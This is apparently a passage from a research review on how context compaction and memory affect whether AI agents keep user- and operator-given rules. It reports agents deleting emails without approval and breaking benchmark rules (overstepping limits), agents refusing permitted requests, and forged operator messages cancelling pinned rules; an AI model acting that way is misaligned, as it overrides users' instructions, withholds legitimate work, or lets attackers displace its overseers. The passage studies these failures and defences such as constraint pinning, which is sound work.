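A full context window forces an agent to discard something, and sometimes it discards a rule it was supposed to follow. The procedure that writes the summary determines whether the rule is kept, and keeping it takes very little room. Chen's rules took about 47 tokens each, which is 0.03% of a 160,000-token context. These failures therefore don't prove that finite memory makes agents unsafe.

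Summaries can omit a rule even when they have room for it, which suggests that space is not the main problem. Chen's experiment tested different summary lengths with a rule of roughly 35 words. At 15 words, the rule survived in some form only 23% of the time because the limit left no room for it. At 300 words, there was ample room, yet 12% of summaries still omitted it. The exchange of summaries between GLM and DeepSeek also suggests a cause other than space, since the two models lost the rule at very different rates under the same conditions.

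In one set of agent conversations, Wang and colleagues found that the best open-weight summariser kept about 90% of the constraints when the history was 10,000 tokens long, but fewer than 40% when it was 100,000 tokens long. The summaries stayed about the same length, so a constraint would have taken up the same share of the summary either way, but the summariser had to pick it out of ten times as much material.

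A larger context window would therefore help in practice, because an agent that never fills its window never has to compact. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged fewer than one compaction per run at the 380,000-token threshold. Defenders of the unbounded model can cite this as a case where more memory removes the problem. However, a larger window adds far more memory than is needed to preserve 47 tokens, and it only postpones the first compaction for an agent that keeps running.

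### Breaking a rule without forgetting it

Some failures that look like forgetting happen while the rule is still in the context. In the inbox experiment, Wang and colleagues repeated the user's instruction in the first message after compaction. The agent still deleted emails without approval in 13 of 100 sessions, compared with 30 when the instruction was not repeated.

One example may explain why. The summary dropped the instruction and redescribed the task as deleting promotional emails and spam. An agent in this position has a reminder to wait for approval, but its summary presents deletion as the job, and the user then tells it to continue.

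Agents may also follow rules less reliably over a long run even without compaction. Chen cites Gamage (2026), who found that agents increasingly ignore prohibitions as a conversation gets longer and attributed this to the model's attention being spread over more text. Chen also cites Hadeliya and colleagues (2025), who found that agents' refusals became unstable in long contexts. If this is a general pattern, unbounded memory could make the problem worse, because the rule would stay in the context while the text around it kept growing.

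Chen tested whether the length of the history caused violations and found none when GLM-5.1 had an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens. This shows that length didn't cause the violations in Chen's own short sessions. A working agent's history can be a hundred times longer, and the test doesn't show that an agent would still follow a rule at that length.

Other violations have nothing to do with memory. When Claude Opus 4.6 broke a ProgramBench rule in the first 30 steps, it had received the rule only minutes earlier, so better summaries would not have prevented the violation.

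### Putting the rules back

If agents break rules because a summary omitted them, one remedy is to store the rules separately from the summary. In Chen's version, called constraint pinning, the surrounding program inserts each rule word for word after every compaction and checks that it is still there. With pinning, none of the seven models broke a rule in any session of the main experiment. The result was the same when the relevant rule was one of 16.

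A reminder like this could make an agent too cautious, so Chen also tested requests that the rules allowed, such as emailing a colleague or buying something within the spending limit. Agents with pinned rules carried out 99% of these requests, while agents that had the rule only in their uncompacted history carried out 90% and refused the rest. Perhaps the pinned version made the limits of the rule clearer.

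A simpler measure is to put the rule in the system message, which contains the operator's instructions and which many programs never compact. Compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was there, but raised them by 50 points when the same rule came from the user. Keeping the oldest part of the conversation also preserved the rule in Chen's tests, but only because the rule always came first.

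Pinning requires someone to identify the rules, and people don't always state them as rules. Wang and colleagues use a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each user message and add any standing constraint to a list, which the program then attaches to every summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the constraints, depending on the type of conversation, whereas the summaries alone had kept 1% to 12%.

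Wang and colleagues tested whether this changed behaviour by asking a model to choose between two responses. It chose the one that respected the constraint about 54% of the time with the summary alone, barely better than guessing, and 93% to 96% of the time with the list. Asking the summariser to look out for constraints helped much less. Even with that instruction, fewer than 40% of constraints survived in ordinary chats.

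Users can make an agent slightly more likely to retain an instruction by calling it important, saying that it applies for the whole session, or repeating it. Calling it important raised retention from 9% to 22% with one summariser. Keeping a separate list of instructions works far better than any of these measures.

A list of rules can itself be incomplete or out of date. Wang and colleagues' extractor reads only the user's messages, so it will miss a policy the agent found in a company document. Chen's method covers only rules that someone can quote, so it excludes unstated expectations. If nobody removes a rule from the list when the user withdraws it, the agent will keep asking for permission it already has.

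A pinned rule is also just text to the model, so if a later message claims to come from the operator and cancels the rule, the model can't reliably verify the claim. In Chen's tests, labelling the rule as one that nobody can override in conversation reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it. Chen concludes that operators need a trusted way to change an agent's rules outside the text that the model reads.

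For actions that are hard to undo, a stronger safeguard is to enforce the rule with a separate program, which doesn't depend on the model's memory. The program can block any email deletion until the user clicks a button. This works only for rules that a program can check, such as "do not delete anything until I confirm."

### Memory as a threat to alignment

Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that memory is also a danger. He uses "memory" to mean anything an agent learns while in use and keeps beyond a single session. A language model that starts each session afresh behaves much as it did when its developers tested it, but one that accumulates beliefs may come to behave in ways that nobody tested.

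On this account, an agent's goals can stay the same while a new belief changes what they require. Suppose training has made an agent helpful and honest towards people. If it then concludes that some animals or AI systems count as people, and remembers this, it will apply the same values very differently.

Such memories are hard to filter out because agents store them the same way they store useful ones, such as which folder a report belongs in. Herd also argues that developers have strong commercial reasons to add memory, since a worker who can't learn on the job is of limited use.

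Herd thinks it is very hard to predict whether the change would be for the worse. An agent that reflects on its values and remembers its conclusions might instead settle on a more consistent version of them. His evidence is thin. He mentions chatbots that claimed to be self-aware and long conversations between models that ended in radical statements, but says he has neither studied these reports closely nor reproduced them. He proposes testing the idea in text-based worlds with simple agents, which would not need to be good at real work.

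When Herd wrote this in April 2025, he knew of no agent that directed its own long-term memory in the way he had in mind. Ten months later, Yue's agent responded to her complaint by adding a rule to its memory file requiring it to show its plan and get explicit approval before any bulk operation. Yue would presumably welcome this change, but the agent chose the lesson itself and could have stored a mistaken one.

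Chen's results suggest how to reconcile Herd's argument with the evidence on compaction. When an agent loses something from its context, it falls back on what it learned in training. That is reassuring if it lost a strange belief it had picked up along the way, but harmful if it lost a rule that only this user or company had given it. Clearing an agent's memory therefore protects the norms it learned in training but removes local instructions, while persistent memory keeps those instructions but leaves the norms less protected.

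However, compaction doesn't fully reset an agent. The summary can drop the user's instruction while keeping the agent's account of what it is doing, as in the inbox session where the task had become deleting spam. In another of Chen's tests, the proportion of sessions with a violation rose from zero to 78% over four rounds of compaction. Herd thinks summarising the context raises fewer concerns about how an agent's beliefs develop over time than other kinds of memory do. That may be too optimistic for an agent that works from a repeatedly rewritten summary.

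In *Perfect Memory Might Be Anti-Alignment*, RobD (2025) goes further and argues that an agent needs to forget to have stable values. In RobD's view, people form convictions partly because old doubts fade, and get along partly because memories of old offences fade too. An agent that recalled everything with equal force would therefore reopen every question and never forgive anyone. The post offers predictions but no evidence. LessWrong's moderators rejected it, citing its quality and apparent reliance on a language model, though RobD denied that a model had written it.

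The argument is also narrower than its title suggests, since RobD concedes that it doesn't apply to an agent that remembers everything but gives some memories more weight than others. An agent can keep an unlimited archive without consulting all of it for every decision. One of RobD's proposals combines a fading working memory with a permanent archive.

An agent with a small memory can still be unforgiving. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player needs only two states, or one bit of memory, to punish a single defection forever. A forgiving player may need more memory, for example to count the rounds since the defection.
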